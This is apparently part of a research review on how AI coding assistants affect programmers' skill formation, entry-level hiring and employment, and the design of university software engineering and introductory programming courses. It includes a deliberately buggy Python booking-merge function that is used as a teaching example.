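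Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for habits that AI use might produce: solving more puzzles at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts overall and making fewer quick corrections. Among 5,283 ordinary users, those who showed these habits more strongly (by one standard deviation) gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, when the average user in the study gained about 300. Among 1,407 users who had also reached one of two elite contests, the association was close to zero. Both contests ban AI and are supervised. In one of them, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, contestants who started competing after Copilot appeared and whose habits had moved further in this direction were on teams that solved about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8.

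Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds for these contests, which also ban AI, remove people who used it as a substitute and leave those who used it as a complement. That would fit the smaller experiments, but the evidence is weak. The contrast between ordinary and elite users is barely significant (p = 0.048) and could partly reflect which elite users stayed active. The change in habits didn't clearly coincide with either AI release, and it was biggest on fairly hard puzzles instead of the easy ones AI was best at, so it may partly have other causes. Ordinary users could also use AI in the online contests that set their ratings. The study's main advantage over short experiments is that it measures some people's performance without AI after years of practice.

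### Performing and having learned

Learning researchers distinguish performance, how well someone does a task while practising, from learning, the lasting change that shows up later and in new conditions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) applies this distinction to AI by defining learning as a person's ability without the tool after a period of use, minus their ability without it before. Logs of AI use and the pull request counts from the Copilot trials don't measure ability without the tool at either point.

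Performance turns out to be a poor guide to learning:

| Experiment | With AI available | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin, Trio | About 2 minutes faster, possibly by chance | 15 to 17 points lower |
| Bergh and Vassar, C programs | Coding score 89%, against 69% | 13 points lower after two days |
| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot | Practice scores 48% higher | Exam scores 17% lower |
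| School mathematics, hints only | Practice scores 127% higher | No detectable loss |
| Contractor and Reyes, new topics | Essays 0.34 standard deviations better | Test scores 0.21 standard deviations higher after a week |

The mathematics results come from a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Fan ranks it among the strongest evidence because the researchers randomised the kind of help students got as well as their access to AI. The 17% in that trial is a proportion, unlike the 17 points in the Trio trial. Contractor and Reyes include it in a list of six experiments that steered learners towards using AI for understanding. In four of the six, these learners scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than learners who used the same tool without steering. These experiments are better evidence than the Trio trial that the way people use AI matters, but none of this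 evidence comes from professional developers.

The trials may conflict because AI took over different work in each. The Middlebury students had to learn facts and mechanisms, which come mostly from reading. Those with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, so AI took over the work that mattered less for the test. In the Trio trial, participants practised by writing and fixing code, and half of those the researchers classified handed much of that work to AI.

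The rules also differed. The students had 35 minutes to learn with or without AI, most used all of it, and they earned lottery tickets for correct answers. The programmers worked as fast as they could for a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes warn that students doing ordinary coursework may use AI to finish sooner, and so could learn less overall. A developer with a deadline and a beginner trying to get through a programming assignment are both probably closer to the Trio participants than to the students, so the kind of help matters to anyone setting rules for a first course.

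To settle the question for programming, researchers could repeat the Trio tasks with four randomly assigned groups: no AI, an assistant that explains but won't write code, one that writes code on request, and an agent. Half of each group would work for a fixed time, and the rest would stop when they finished. Everyone would take a debugging test the same day and again a month later, then build something new with Trio without help. This would separate the effect of the type of help from the effects of ability and time pressure. The obstacle is sample size, because detecting an effect as large as the Trio trial's takes about 30 people per group, but detecting one the size of the Middlebury gain takes about 200 per group, or 800 in all.

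## Entry-level developers: how they work and what employers ask of them

The Trio trial and similar experiments followed people for hours or days, but new developers learn for years, mostly at work, where their use of an assistant depends partly on their employers. In *Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice*, Alencar, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 75 engineers with no more than two years' experience, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 58 (77%) used a language model daily or almost daily. This figure doesn't represent junior engineers in general, because the survey accepted only people who already used these tools at work.

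Of the 75, 35 described writing a detailed prompt and then checking, testing or refining the result. Another 15 mainly wanted quick help with small tasks. Only three used the assistant mainly to understand things. One of them tries each task first and then asks ChatGPT why an error occurred, much like the Trio participants who asked about concepts and wrote their own code. When asked which technical skills they relied on, 30 mentioned prompting, 27 checking the output, 23 debugging and only six testing.

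The real share of careful users may be lower than reported, because people know they are supposed to check AI-written code. Of the 75 respondents, 41 said they had learned little or nothing about language models at university, or left the question blank. Some had studied before the tools were widely available.

### Leaning on the agent, or refusing it

A practical task can show what juniors do when they get stuck, which a survey can't. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) gave ten engineers, each with at most a year of full-time work, half an hour to repair a web application in Cursor. The application had three faults and gave no error messages. Five senior engineers had helped choose the task, and five others later reviewed the juniors' code and prompts.

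In code they knew well, the juniors kept tight control by limiting the assistant to small edits or typing the fix themselves. In unfamiliar code, their approaches differed. One trusted Cursor more than their own judgement when a project was new. Another compared coding with agents to free fall, and could imagine pressing the agent button over and over at work. Others rejected every suggestion and asked for the smallest possible change, because they refused to read long changes. One who knew little JavaScript hesitated to let the agent edit anything, and afterwards thought that had been too cautious.

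One junior participant rightly stopped Cursor when it kept adding edits for a problem that needed three lines, and another objected to a change that was fine. Both lacked a way to judge the output. The seniors could work around this in unfamiliar code. For example, one asked the assistant to trace a request's path through the program, which is easy to verify.

Time pressure led the juniors to use the agent, and many said they wouldn't use AI if they had much longer. Of the 20 engineers in the study, 16 worked at companies that encouraged AI use, and some had to use a particular tool regularly, while others could use only approved ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that company policy limits engineers' choices more than their own preferences do.

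After the task, the juniors' average rating of their own ability to code without AI fell from 3.9 to 3.3 out of 5. The study had no group working without AI, though, and spending half an hour on a silent bug could lower anyone's confidence.

### The work that makes seniors

Yu and Moon (2026) argue in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* that AI is taking away the work through which juniors become seniors. Companies used to give juniors minor bug fixes, routine features and tests. Seniors now do these jobs themselves with an AI assistant. Juniors therefore make fewer of the mistakes that teach people what bad code looks like, and without that experience they can't check what an assistant writes. Eventually companies run short of seniors, who do that checking.

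The evidence comes from 14 interviews in South Korea in March 2026, six with engineers who had at least six years' experience and eight with students or recent graduates who hadn't yet started their careers. The senior engineers mostly confirmed that AI had taken over junior work. One startup founder had let many juniors go in late 2025 and noticed no loss of productivity. He asked what a junior could do better than "a 100,000-won Claude subscription" (less than $100). However, a senior engineer at a large company said that juniors there did and learned much the same as before, with AI added. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes may protect junior work in big firms, which is plausible but rests on a contrast between two people.

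The claim about lost learning is harder to support, because the eight juniors could describe mostly what they had missed at university. One had earned the same grade in two similar courses but learned much more in the one where AI couldn't do the assignments. The Trio trial supports the claim for short tasks, but it can't show whether today's juniors will be worse senior developers in ten years. The predicted shortage of seniors also depends on agents continuing to need human checking, since companies will need fewer seniors if agents can reliably verify their own work.

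A founder who accepted the whole argument would still have little reason to act on it alone, because training a junior costs money now and the junior may be working for a competitor by the time she is a senior. Yu and Moon make a related point, that the people who cut junior jobs don't bear the later cost.

One of their seniors described a partial remedy that takes little effort. Newcomers to her team start by finding an error as small as a missing full stop in a live product, and take the correction through a commit, a pull request, a review and a release. They then get larger tasks with no instructions on how to solve them, and finally must find a problem themselves. An agent could add the full stop in seconds, but the newcomer would not learn how the team's work reaches users.

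### What interviewers look for

In *Four Years of GenAI*, Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people involved in hiring, in 10 countries, and 56 university teachers, in 17 countries, about the same 12 skills. Every hiring professional who answered rated judging AI output as very or extremely important for entry-level engineers. Of the hiring professionals, 96% gave that rating to using AI tools responsibly and effectively, and 92% gave it to learning independently. Documentation ranked last, at 48%.

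The biggest gaps they see in recent graduates are mostly in older skills:

| Skill | Hiring professionals who see a large gap |
|---|---|
| Code review | 67% |
| Debugging | 61% |
| Judging AI output | 59% |

These percentages are consistent with about 18 respondents, in which case the difference between code review and debugging would be one person. The survey also can't show that AI caused the gaps. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research from before ChatGPT in which employers already complained about graduates' problem-solving and testing.

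Teachers are much less worried, and only 23% rated graduates as weak at code review. Some of the difference may come from wording, since the researchers asked teachers how proficient graduates were and hiring professionals how large the gap in graduates' skills was. Still, the two groups differed significantly on six skills, including debugging, understanding code and breaking a problem into parts. Both groups could be right, because teachers usually see students work on projects built for a course, while employers see graduates work on large, old ones.

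Of the 24 hiring professionals, 14 had changed how they evaluate candidates, though not all in the same way. The most common change is to watch candidates work with an AI assistant during the interview. One interviewer asks candidates to share their screen while they prompt, another has replaced whiteboard questions with pair programming, and a third has candidates fix a bug, add a feature or review code in an existing project. Others ask more about system design or about how AI tools work.

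Half of the employers surveyed allow AI in technical interviews, usually because candidates will use it on the job anyway. Those who forbid it mostly want to see what a candidate can do unaided. Only 27% were very or extremely confident that they could tell a candidate's own skill from AI-assisted work. One employer described people who used AI to prepare well for the interview and then fell short once hired.

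Employers also expect developers to answer for code they didn't write. Of the company AI policies that respondents described, a third explicitly make developers responsible for the correctness of AI output. More companies may expect this, since some may take it for granted and respondents were summarising from memory or in a few words. A junior developer in the study by Feng and colleagues described the same expectation, saying that seniors have to trust that you tested your code, and that sometimes you wake up to find something broken.

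Mahmoud and colleagues recruited their small sample mostly through their own contacts and social media. Nearly four in five of the hiring professionals worked in technology, so the results are weak evidence about banks, hospitals or governments that hire developers.

### What expert users of AI know

Interviewers' wishes may not match what the work requires. Kam, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *What do professional software developers need to know to succeed*, approached the question from the work itself. They brought eight developers who used AI heavily to a workshop lasting two and a half days in mid-2024, and had them break their jobs into tasks and list the knowledge each one needed. Thirteen Google developers advised before and afterwards. The result covers 75 tasks and four groups of skills:

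| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Using generative AI | Knowing what the tools can and can't do, giving them context, spotting their errors |
| Core software engineering | Writing maintainable code, testing, debugging, system design, judging risks before release |
| Neighbouring engineering fields | Security, technical regulations, new technologies |
| Knowledge outside engineering | Users, customers, the business, competitors |

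The groups work together in nearly every task. A developer works out what information the tool needs, makes the request, evaluates the result, steers the tool with feedback, improves the result by hand and documents it. Writing a prompt is only part of the second step, and all six steps need knowledge of engineering or the business, so a course on prompting alone would leave out most of the work. Of the 75 tasks, 58 belonged at least partly to planning and 42 to coding.

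Kam and colleagues conclude that tomorrow's developer will need the skills of today's senior, which goes further than their evidence. They chose panellists who were experienced and who said AI had a major or transformative effect on their work, so their list of skills naturally describes a senior and can't show how much of it a beginner needs on the first day. At Microsoft, the more junior developers gained at least as much from Copilot as the others, although Kam and colleagues cite McKinsey research in which developers with under a year's experience sometimes took 7–10% longer with AI. The workshop also took place before agents were usable. Agents probably make evaluating and steering more important, but nobody has repeated the exercise with them.

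### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study whom employers hire, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers. The August version covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. Software development is in the most exposed fifth.

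Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. If both groups had begun with 100 young workers, they would now have 89 and 110:

shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 0.19, or 19%

The 19% shortfall in young workers' employment in exposed jobs arose because employers hired fewer of them. Young workers left these jobs no more often than before. Roughly half of the shortfall is growth that did not happen in the exposed jobs. In July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable shortfall, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

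The 19% figure covers all exposed occupations, including customer service, and the gap remains when the researchers leave out computer jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the analysis monthly, has a separate chart for software developers. It shows that employment fell a lot among those aged 22 to 25, fell modestly among the next-youngest groups, and grew among older developers.

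Students seem to be reacting to the job market. *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (ABC News, 2026) reports that enrolment in computer and information sciences at four-year US institutions was more than 8% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. It also reports that entry-level hiring has cooled, but the index it links to counts job postings for developers at all levels. Students who start a degree in 2026 will look for work around 2030, when hiring may be quite different.

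### Interest rates, over-hiring and degrees

AI is only one of several possible causes. Borrowing was very cheap until 2022, and technology companies hired heavily. Then interest rates rose, and hiring slowed at about the time ChatGPT appeared. To test this and other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while allowing for other differences between them:

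| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. In an earlier note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also conclude that rates poorly explain the fall in entry-level hiring.

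Some of the drop among young developers could be a correction for over-hiring during the pandemic, because software companies' boom was probably bigger than most. Over-hiring doesn't fully explain the later fall across all exposed occupations, since young workers' relative position there had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022.

Education matters most. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and the remainder could be due to chance. The data can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Graduates of all kinds may face a weak market, in which case the unadjusted gap overstates AI's effect. Or AI may be good at the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect.

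The timing of the decline limits how much of it AI could explain. With the broadest set of controls in an earlier version of the study, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier drop mostly to other causes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the August revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They add that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method. They rightly call their findings descriptive.

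In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, however, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a US government household survey and found that unemployment among recent graduates was not clearly higher in June to August 2026 than in earlier summers. It also hadn't risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. These findings held when they also counted people who had stopped looking for work but still wanted a job.

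This conflicts with the payroll study less than it seems to. A graduate who wanted to be a developer and now works in a shop counts as employed in the survey but isn't counted among the developers in the payroll data. The survey result also covers graduates in every subject, so a bad year for programmers could easily go unnoticed in the average. Chen and Stratton's company data don't settle the matter either, because their upper limit on lost engineering jobs was so loose.

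Young people are getting fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, including software, and AI has probably contributed to this since 2024. It could account for anywhere from very little to most of the decline.

### Wanting, testing and hiring

These results come from different employers, so they can't show whether any one company hires the people it says it wants. Together, they suggest that employers value judgement. Hiring professionals rank judging AI output highest, many now test it by watching candidates prompt an AI tool and then review and repair its output, and employment has held up for experienced people, who are most likely to have this skill. Hiring professionals are more divided on AI skills themselves. Half strongly prefer candidates who show them, but a third have no preference.

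Nearly all the hiring professionals say they value the ability to learn independently. That ability matters most in people who don't know much yet, but employers are hiring fewer of them. Companies that want juniors who can learn need to give them work that develops their skills.

Only a third of the hiring professionals reported an official policy on AI in candidate evaluation, so a graduate may face one interviewer who bans AI assistants and another who wants to watch her use one. She can prepare for both by trying to fix a bug in an unfamiliar project on her own, then having an agent attempt the same bug. She can then review the agent's change and explain aloud which fix she would merge and why. The explanation matters in either interview because several hiring professionals found it the hardest part to fake.

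## What 23 university courses on AI-assisted software engineering teach

Employers increasingly watch candidates direct and check an AI tool, but teachers have no official curriculum for teaching this. The standard guidelines for undergraduate software engineering degrees, SE2014 from the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, set out what graduates should know and how to arrange a degree. Much of that still applies, judging by the skills that Kam and colleagues' expert AI users listed. But SE2014 is about seven years older than GitHub Copilot, so it doesn't cover what to teach about AI assistants or how to grade a program that an agent mostly wrote.

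Teachers have therefore designed their own courses. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (Geng, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines the public materials of 23 of these courses.

### How the researchers found the courses

In March 2026 the researchers searched Google for university and GitHub pages that mentioned software engineering or software development along with a term such as "LLM" or "AI-assisted". They found 32 for-credit US courses aimed at advanced undergraduates. After reading the materials, they kept the 23 that presented generative AI as part of software engineering, covered at least two stages of development and required students to use AI for graded work.

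Only five of the 23 courses date from before autumn 2025. The search missed courses that keep their materials behind a login, so the sample can't show how common such teaching is. The course pages are also incomplete. Only 12 publish learning objectives, 18 list topics, 14 give a conventional percentage breakdown of grades and nine name the AI tools used.

The 23 designs aren't independent either. At the University of Memphis, Fleming's *AI Tools for Software Development* (2026) has the same title as a Carnegie Mellon course and copies its description and structure nearly word for word. Kellogg's *Syllabus* (2026) for a course at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) credits similar courses at Carnegie Mellon, Washington, Virginia and Maryland, universities that all have courses in the sample. When several courses share a feature, some may have borrowed it from others.

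### Objectives, topics and tools

Three of the researchers labelled all 86 published objectives together, settling disagreements by discussion. These are some of the results:

| Learning objective | Courses (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Apply best practices for using AI | 6 |
| Build software with AI tools | 5 |
| Evaluate software and AI output | 5 |
| Build AI-based tools for software engineering | 4 |
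| Develop general software engineering skills | 4 |
| Test software with AI | 2 |
| Decide when to trust AI | 2 |
| Debug software systematically | 1 |

The most common objective, working with AI, appears in only half the courses. Geng and colleagues note that courses usually describe it in broad terms, which makes it hard to test whether a student can do it.

The topic lists look more practical. Of the 18 courses that publish one, 12 cover the basics of AI and machine learning, ten cover testing, ten cover agents and nine cover prompting. Seven cover debugging and five cover deployment (releasing software to users). Only two cover "brownfield" development (changing existing software).

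The nine courses that name their tools mention 16 in total. Claude Code is the most common, followed by Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and 11 of the tools appear in only one course each. Only three courses list tool-specific knowledge as a topic, which is sensible because a tool can change completely before a student starts her first job.

### One web application in fifteen weeks

The Carnegie Mellon course shows what this teaching looks like in practice. The schedule in Begel and Henley's *AI Tools for Software Development* (2025) takes teams of two or three students through a single project:

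| Weeks | Classes | What teams hand in |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Vibe coding", or building software mostly by prompting, from scratch and in an existing codebase | Nothing yet |
| 3–4 | Interviewing users, writing requirements and specifications | Requirements, then detailed specifications |
| 5–6 | The part of the application that users see | Working screens |
| 7–9 | The part that runs on a server | Working server code |
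| 10–11 | Testing | Tests that run on every commit |
| 12–13 | Deployment | The application, live on the web |
| 14–15 | Monitoring and presentations | A demonstration and an account of what went wrong |

Teams had to redo their specifications by 31 October, nine days after the server code was due. The schedule doesn't include a reason, but weaknesses in a specification are easier to see once an agent has tried to build from it.

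In the testing assignment, *Project 5*, students may change generated code only by prompting the model, not by hand. For each of four important files, they have the model write a plain-English list of tests and then turn the list into code. The tests should exercise 80% of the possible paths through each function. Students lose marks if the model writes tests for functions that don't exist or several tests that check the same thing. They hand in all their exchanges with the model and a one-page essay on how they checked its work.

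This is good practice in steering a model, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the tests are based on existing code. A model that read the faulty discount-code function in Ana's shop could easily write a test that checks that the shop rejects "save10". That test would pass and count towards the 80%, then fail if someone corrected the fault. The course spends part of one class on writing tests before code.

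The other weakness is that the model does the debugging. When a test fails, the instructions tell students to ask for three possible fixes and choose one. Choosing takes some judgement, but the students don't have to find the fault themselves. The lowest scorers in the Trio trial used their assistant in much the same way.

According to the course's *Syllabus*, in-class activities are worth 46% of the grade, the project 42% and essays 12%. There is no exam. Students must write the essays without AI, but nobody supervises them as they write.

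Kellogg's course at NJIT is similar, but its project is deliberately too big for students to code by hand. They therefore can't avoid the tools that way, and nobody on the team is likely to have read all the code.

### Building an agent manager at Michigan

The University of Michigan's *Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out a very different plan for autumn 2026. Students work mostly alone. They spend three weeks learning to prompt and write specifications with the tool Aider, then three weeks writing scripts that coordinate several agents. In the remaining weeks they build an orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to agents, runs their tools safely and measures the agents' performance. Students pay about $200 for access to models.

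This explains why four of the courses aim to teach students to build AI-based tools. That training is useful for engineers who will build such tools, but most developers will use agents to write software for shops, banks or hospitals. "Evaluation" is also ambiguous here. At Michigan it includes measuring how well an agent performs across many tasks, which is a different skill from finding the mistake in one pull request.

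Michigan takes more care than Carnegie Mellon to ensure that each student understands the code. Its syllabus requires students to understand every line they submit and bases the grade on understanding code instead of generating it. The main check is an individual oral defence of 30 to 45 minutes, with a live demonstration and technical questions.

The defence has little weight, however. It makes up 20% of a phase worth 50% of the grade, so 10% overall. A student who scored 95% on everything else and zero in the defence would finish with

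0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 0% = 85.5%

which is a B, unless the teachers treated the failure as misconduct. She would also have had to show her work to a teaching assistant in weekly labs, so she would be unlikely to get that far with no understanding at all. But the numbers don't match the stated principle very well.

### What the grades reward

Michigan is fairly typical in basing most of the grade on what students build. Across the 14 courses with percentage grades, Geng and colleagues recorded how much of the grade involved different kinds of work. The kinds overlap, so the percentages don't add up to 100:

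| Kind of work | Courses (of 14) | Median share of grade in those courses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that requires AI | 14 | 70% | 20–100% |
| Programming | 14 | 70% | 20–95% |
| Work done in class | 14 | 31% | 5–80% |
| Group work | 12 | 55% | 5–90% |
| Proctored (supervised) tests | 3 | 20% | 10–30% |

All 14 courses require AI because the study excluded courses that didn't. The 70% figure is more informative because the selection didn't force it to be so high.

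A grade like this mostly records what a team and its agents can produce together, so it is poor evidence of what any one student knows. According to the abstract of Fein, Fraser and Herbold (2026), in *AI-Driven Software Development*, AI-generated code likewise undermines grading by whether code works. In *Barriers that Programming Instructors Face While Performing Emergency Pedagogical Design* (2025), six instructors described students who did well on take-home or automatically graded work and then struggled under supervision.

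The 14 courses may assess individual students more than the table suggests. The researchers had no separate category for oral defences, and some in-class work probably shows teachers which students understand the code. But only three of the 14 state that they use a supervised test.

### The wider move to supervised exams

Programming teachers in general have gone the other way. Gordon, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *ACM Task Force on Generative AI and Programming Assessment Final Report*, describe a survey that ran from May to October 2025 and drew 763 responses from 49 countries, though many people skipped questions. Of the 459 who answered a question about assessment, 68% had changed theirs because of AI, and 276 described how:

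| Change | Responses |
|---|---|
| More in-person or proctored exams | 56 |
| Less weight on take-home assignments | 38 |
| Oral exams or defences | 36 |
| Exams and assignments on paper | 35 |
| Projects that AI can't easily complete | 34 |
| Blocking AI, for example by cutting internet access | 26 |
| Grading the process more than the finished program | 19 |
| Assignments that allow or require AI | 16 |

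Supervised exams are the most common change, but only about a fifth of the 276 teachers mentioned them. These counts are rough minimums, partly because teachers wrote whatever came to mind. Claude then sorted the answers into themes, and the researchers removed those it had put in the wrong one, but they don't report looking for answers it had missed.

The survey's results differ from the 23 courses partly because the students are different. Beginner undergraduate courses were the most common type in the survey, at 36%, and only 28 of the courses described were in software engineering. Teachers have good reason to test students without AI if those students can't yet write a loop. Advanced courses often assume that students can already program, although Carnegie Mellon's has no formal prerequisites. The survey also attracted teachers who cared enough about AI to answer it, so 68% probably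 overstates the share who had changed their assessment.

Many of the others may not know what to do. Of 514 respondents, 48% said a lack of examples of good practice had held them back, and 66% of the 428 who answered another question wanted training on how to revise assessment. Geng and colleagues give them examples but no evidence about which ones are good.

### Examining a hundred students

Oral exams could let instructors keep AI-assisted projects and still find out which students understand them. According to *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), their two recurring limits are that examiners' hours grow with enrolment and that consistent grading depends on a script. A Michigan-style defence for 100 students would take 50 to 75 hours, not counting the time to record grades.

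*AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on an online workshop, describes a teacher who calls only some students each week, so that nobody knows whose turn it is. If a teacher with 100 students picked 10 at random every week for 14 weeks and questioned each for ten minutes, it would take about 23 hours. Each student would have a 0.9^14, or about 23%, chance of never being picked, so roughly 23 would finish the course unexamined, but they would still have had to prepare. If the teacher never picked anyone twice, everyone would get a turn, but students who had already had theirs could relax.

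Workshop participants also suggested recording the exams, with students' consent, and holding back all grades until everyone has finished, so that examiners can compare the first student with the last. The instructors in the *Barriers* study worried that teaching assistants might grade oral exams inconsistently, but none reported formally checking.

Short quizzes take much less staff time. The University of Texas at Austin's *CS 378 Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), which began after Geng and colleagues did their search, lets students use agents on all homework. On the day each homework is due, the whole class takes a seven-minute quiz on it at the same time, without AI. A quiz this short can't reveal much about a student's design decisions, but students who have never looked at their agent's code will probably do badly. The final project also ends with a live defence of about 20 minutes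 per team.

### Skills that few courses list

The studies of working developers suggest which skills are scarce. Compared with these, the published courses are uneven:

| Skill | Listed as an objective (of 12) | Listed as a topic (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging AI output | 5 | 7 |
| Testing | 2 | 10 |
| Debugging | 1 | 7 |
| Deciding when to trust AI | 2 | No such label |
| Working out what users need | 2 | 6 |
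| Deploying software | No such label | 5 |
| Changing existing software | No such label | 2 |
| Code review | No such label | No such label |

The last row is the most striking, given the review delays that Chen and Stratton found and employers' complaints about graduates' reviewing, but it overstates the problem. Kellogg's syllabus has a topic on code review with AI, and the Maryland course, *Effective use of AI coding assistants and agents*, lists reviews as a likely topic. Geng and colleagues probably counted these under a broader label such as software evaluation. The Maryland course also covers what else matters when generated code passes every test, including maintainability, security and whether the program solves the right problem, all of which are useful for a reviewer to consider.

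Texas goes further by having each student or pair open a pull request in a classmate's repository and review the one they receive. In several assignments, the specification also changes after students have built a first version, so they find out whether their agent's code is easy to modify.

The courses have a more serious gap in teaching students to change existing software. Most of them centre on a project, and at Carnegie Mellon, Memphis and NJIT that means a new application. Students there return to their own code over several months, which gives them some experience of dealing with the consequences of their earlier decisions. But they don't have to work out why a stranger wrote something ten years ago, as graduates often do when they join large, old projects. A course could address this without adding weeks by having each team take over another team's application halfway through the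 term, along with whatever documentation that team left.

The courses' other weak point is debugging without help, because an agent can now debug for students in nearly every assignment. Seven courses list debugging as a topic, but a lecture doesn't give students practice finding a fault on their own. A supervised exercise would be easy to add, since all 14 courses with percentage grades already have graded work in class.

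We don't know whether any of these courses makes students better developers. Syllabuses state what teachers intend, and Geng and colleagues had no data on how the classes went or what students learned. A teacher could start to find out by asking students to find a planted fault in an unfamiliar repository without AI in the first week, then repeating the test with a similar repository in the last week. Students in a conventional software engineering course would need to take the same two tests, because most people get better at finding faults over a term anyway.

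## When beginners should start using AI: designs for first programming courses

Many students in a first programming course have never written a loop, and an agent can do nearly any assignment they would normally get. Some teachers want to bring agents into the first course, while others keep AI out for a year. So far the arguments on both sides are better developed than the evidence.

### The agent as a flaky compiler

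A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman, 2026) describes an agent as a "flaky compiler" for ordinary English. It lets far more people build software, because they can describe a program instead of writing it. It is flaky because English is ambiguous, the model makes mistakes, and the same request can produce very different programs. An agent also guesses the meaning of sloppy input that an ordinary compiler would reject.

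Human colleagues also misread requirements and make mistakes. Software engineers guard against this by writing specifications, which state exactly what a program should do, and by testing the result. Universities mostly teach these practices in later years, partly because writing any code at all was hard enough for novices. Agents have removed that difficulty, so Fisler and colleagues want the first course to become an early course in software engineering, where students learn to vouch for the correctness, security and ease of use of what they make.

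A practical reason to hurry is that students at Brown University, where all three teach, often write code for research projects in other departments or for local nonprofits. Fisler warns in Brown University's *Brown professors devise course to explore generative AI in computer science education* (2026) that inexperienced students using agents could do "real damage" there.

Fisler and colleagues admit that teachers know little about teaching software engineering to novices, so they began in spring 2026 with an experimental course, Agentic Studio, for about 20 students who had already taken at least one computer science course. Brown University's *Agentic Studio* explains that experts rely on decades of knowledge when they direct an agent, and easily overlook how much of it a beginner lacks.

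Brown University's course for complete beginners, which started in autumn 2026, takes a more cautious approach than the article. Students learn to program both by hand and with AI. For the first two months, the only AI tools they use are chat tools, and they get agents in the last month. Students write specifications and discuss them with classmates. Then they build the program by hand, have AI build it, or do both and compare the results. Fisler, who teaches the course, keeps the hand-coding because people learn what programs can and can't do by building them.

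### Two semesters without AI

Brigham Young University–Idaho keeps AI out of its beginning courses, including those in the first two semesters. BYU-Idaho's *Why Computer Science Students Spend Two Semesters Learning to Code* (2026) attributes this policy largely to employers, including Apple, Intel and some small start-ups. Nathan Jack, the department chair, says these employers want graduates who can use AI, but they call it a "magnifier" of a weak programmer's mistakes as well as a good programmer's output.

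In class, students read code on paper and write down in pencil what it does. Jack says job interviewers ask the same kind of question. Later, students use AI on projects and are expected to finish in a few weeks what would otherwise take a semester.

The employers' view is plausible, but the department hasn't published a systematic survey, and the article gives no results for students. A rule against AI doesn't stop students from using it at home. The pencil exercises partly deal with that, because a student who let an assistant do her homework will struggle to explain a loop on paper.

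### One assignment, taught both ways

Suppose both courses ask students to write the same small function, which lists the times when a village hall is in use. Several groups can use the hall at once, so their bookings can overlap. The function should turn bookings for 9–11 and 10–12 into one block, 9–12.

In the course without AI, a student might write this in Python:

```
def merge(bookings):
    merged = []
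    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = end
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the bookings by start time and goes through them one by one. If a booking starts before the latest block has ended, the function sets the end of that block to the end of the booking. Otherwise it starts a new block. This works for 9–11 and 10–12, but for 9–12 and 10–11 the fifth line replaces the 12 with 11, and the hall wrongly appears free from 11 to 12. The line should keep the later of the two times, `max(merged[-1][1], end)`. A teacher could print the faulty version and ask students what it returns for 9–12 and 10–11.

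In a course that follows Brown's approach, the student would first write down the inputs, the outputs and some examples, such as "9–12 and 10–11 give 9–12". Then she would ask the AI for two or three versions of the program and compare them. A current model will almost certainly get the loop right, because this is a standard exercise. But it has no way to determine whether 9–10 and 10–11 should become one block. They should if the caretaker only needs to know when to unlock the hall, but not if he sweeps the floor between groups. One version may use `<=` and another `<`. If the student tries both on back-to-back bookings, she'll see that she should have asked the caretaker which result he needs.

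| Mistake | Student specifies, AI writes | Student writes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings aren't sorted first | The AI probably sorts them, and she may never learn why | Tests fail, and she has to work out why |
| A short booking falls inside a long one | Comes up if she includes such an example | Comes up in a test or a pencil exercise, and she has to repair the line |
| Nobody decided what to do with back-to-back bookings | Comes up if the versions disagree | Often hidden, because she picks `<` or `<=` without noticing the choice |
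| She misunderstood what the caretaker wants | Hidden if her examples contain the same misunderstanding | Hidden if her tests contain it |
| She can't explain the loop | Hidden as long as the tests pass | Obvious almost at once |

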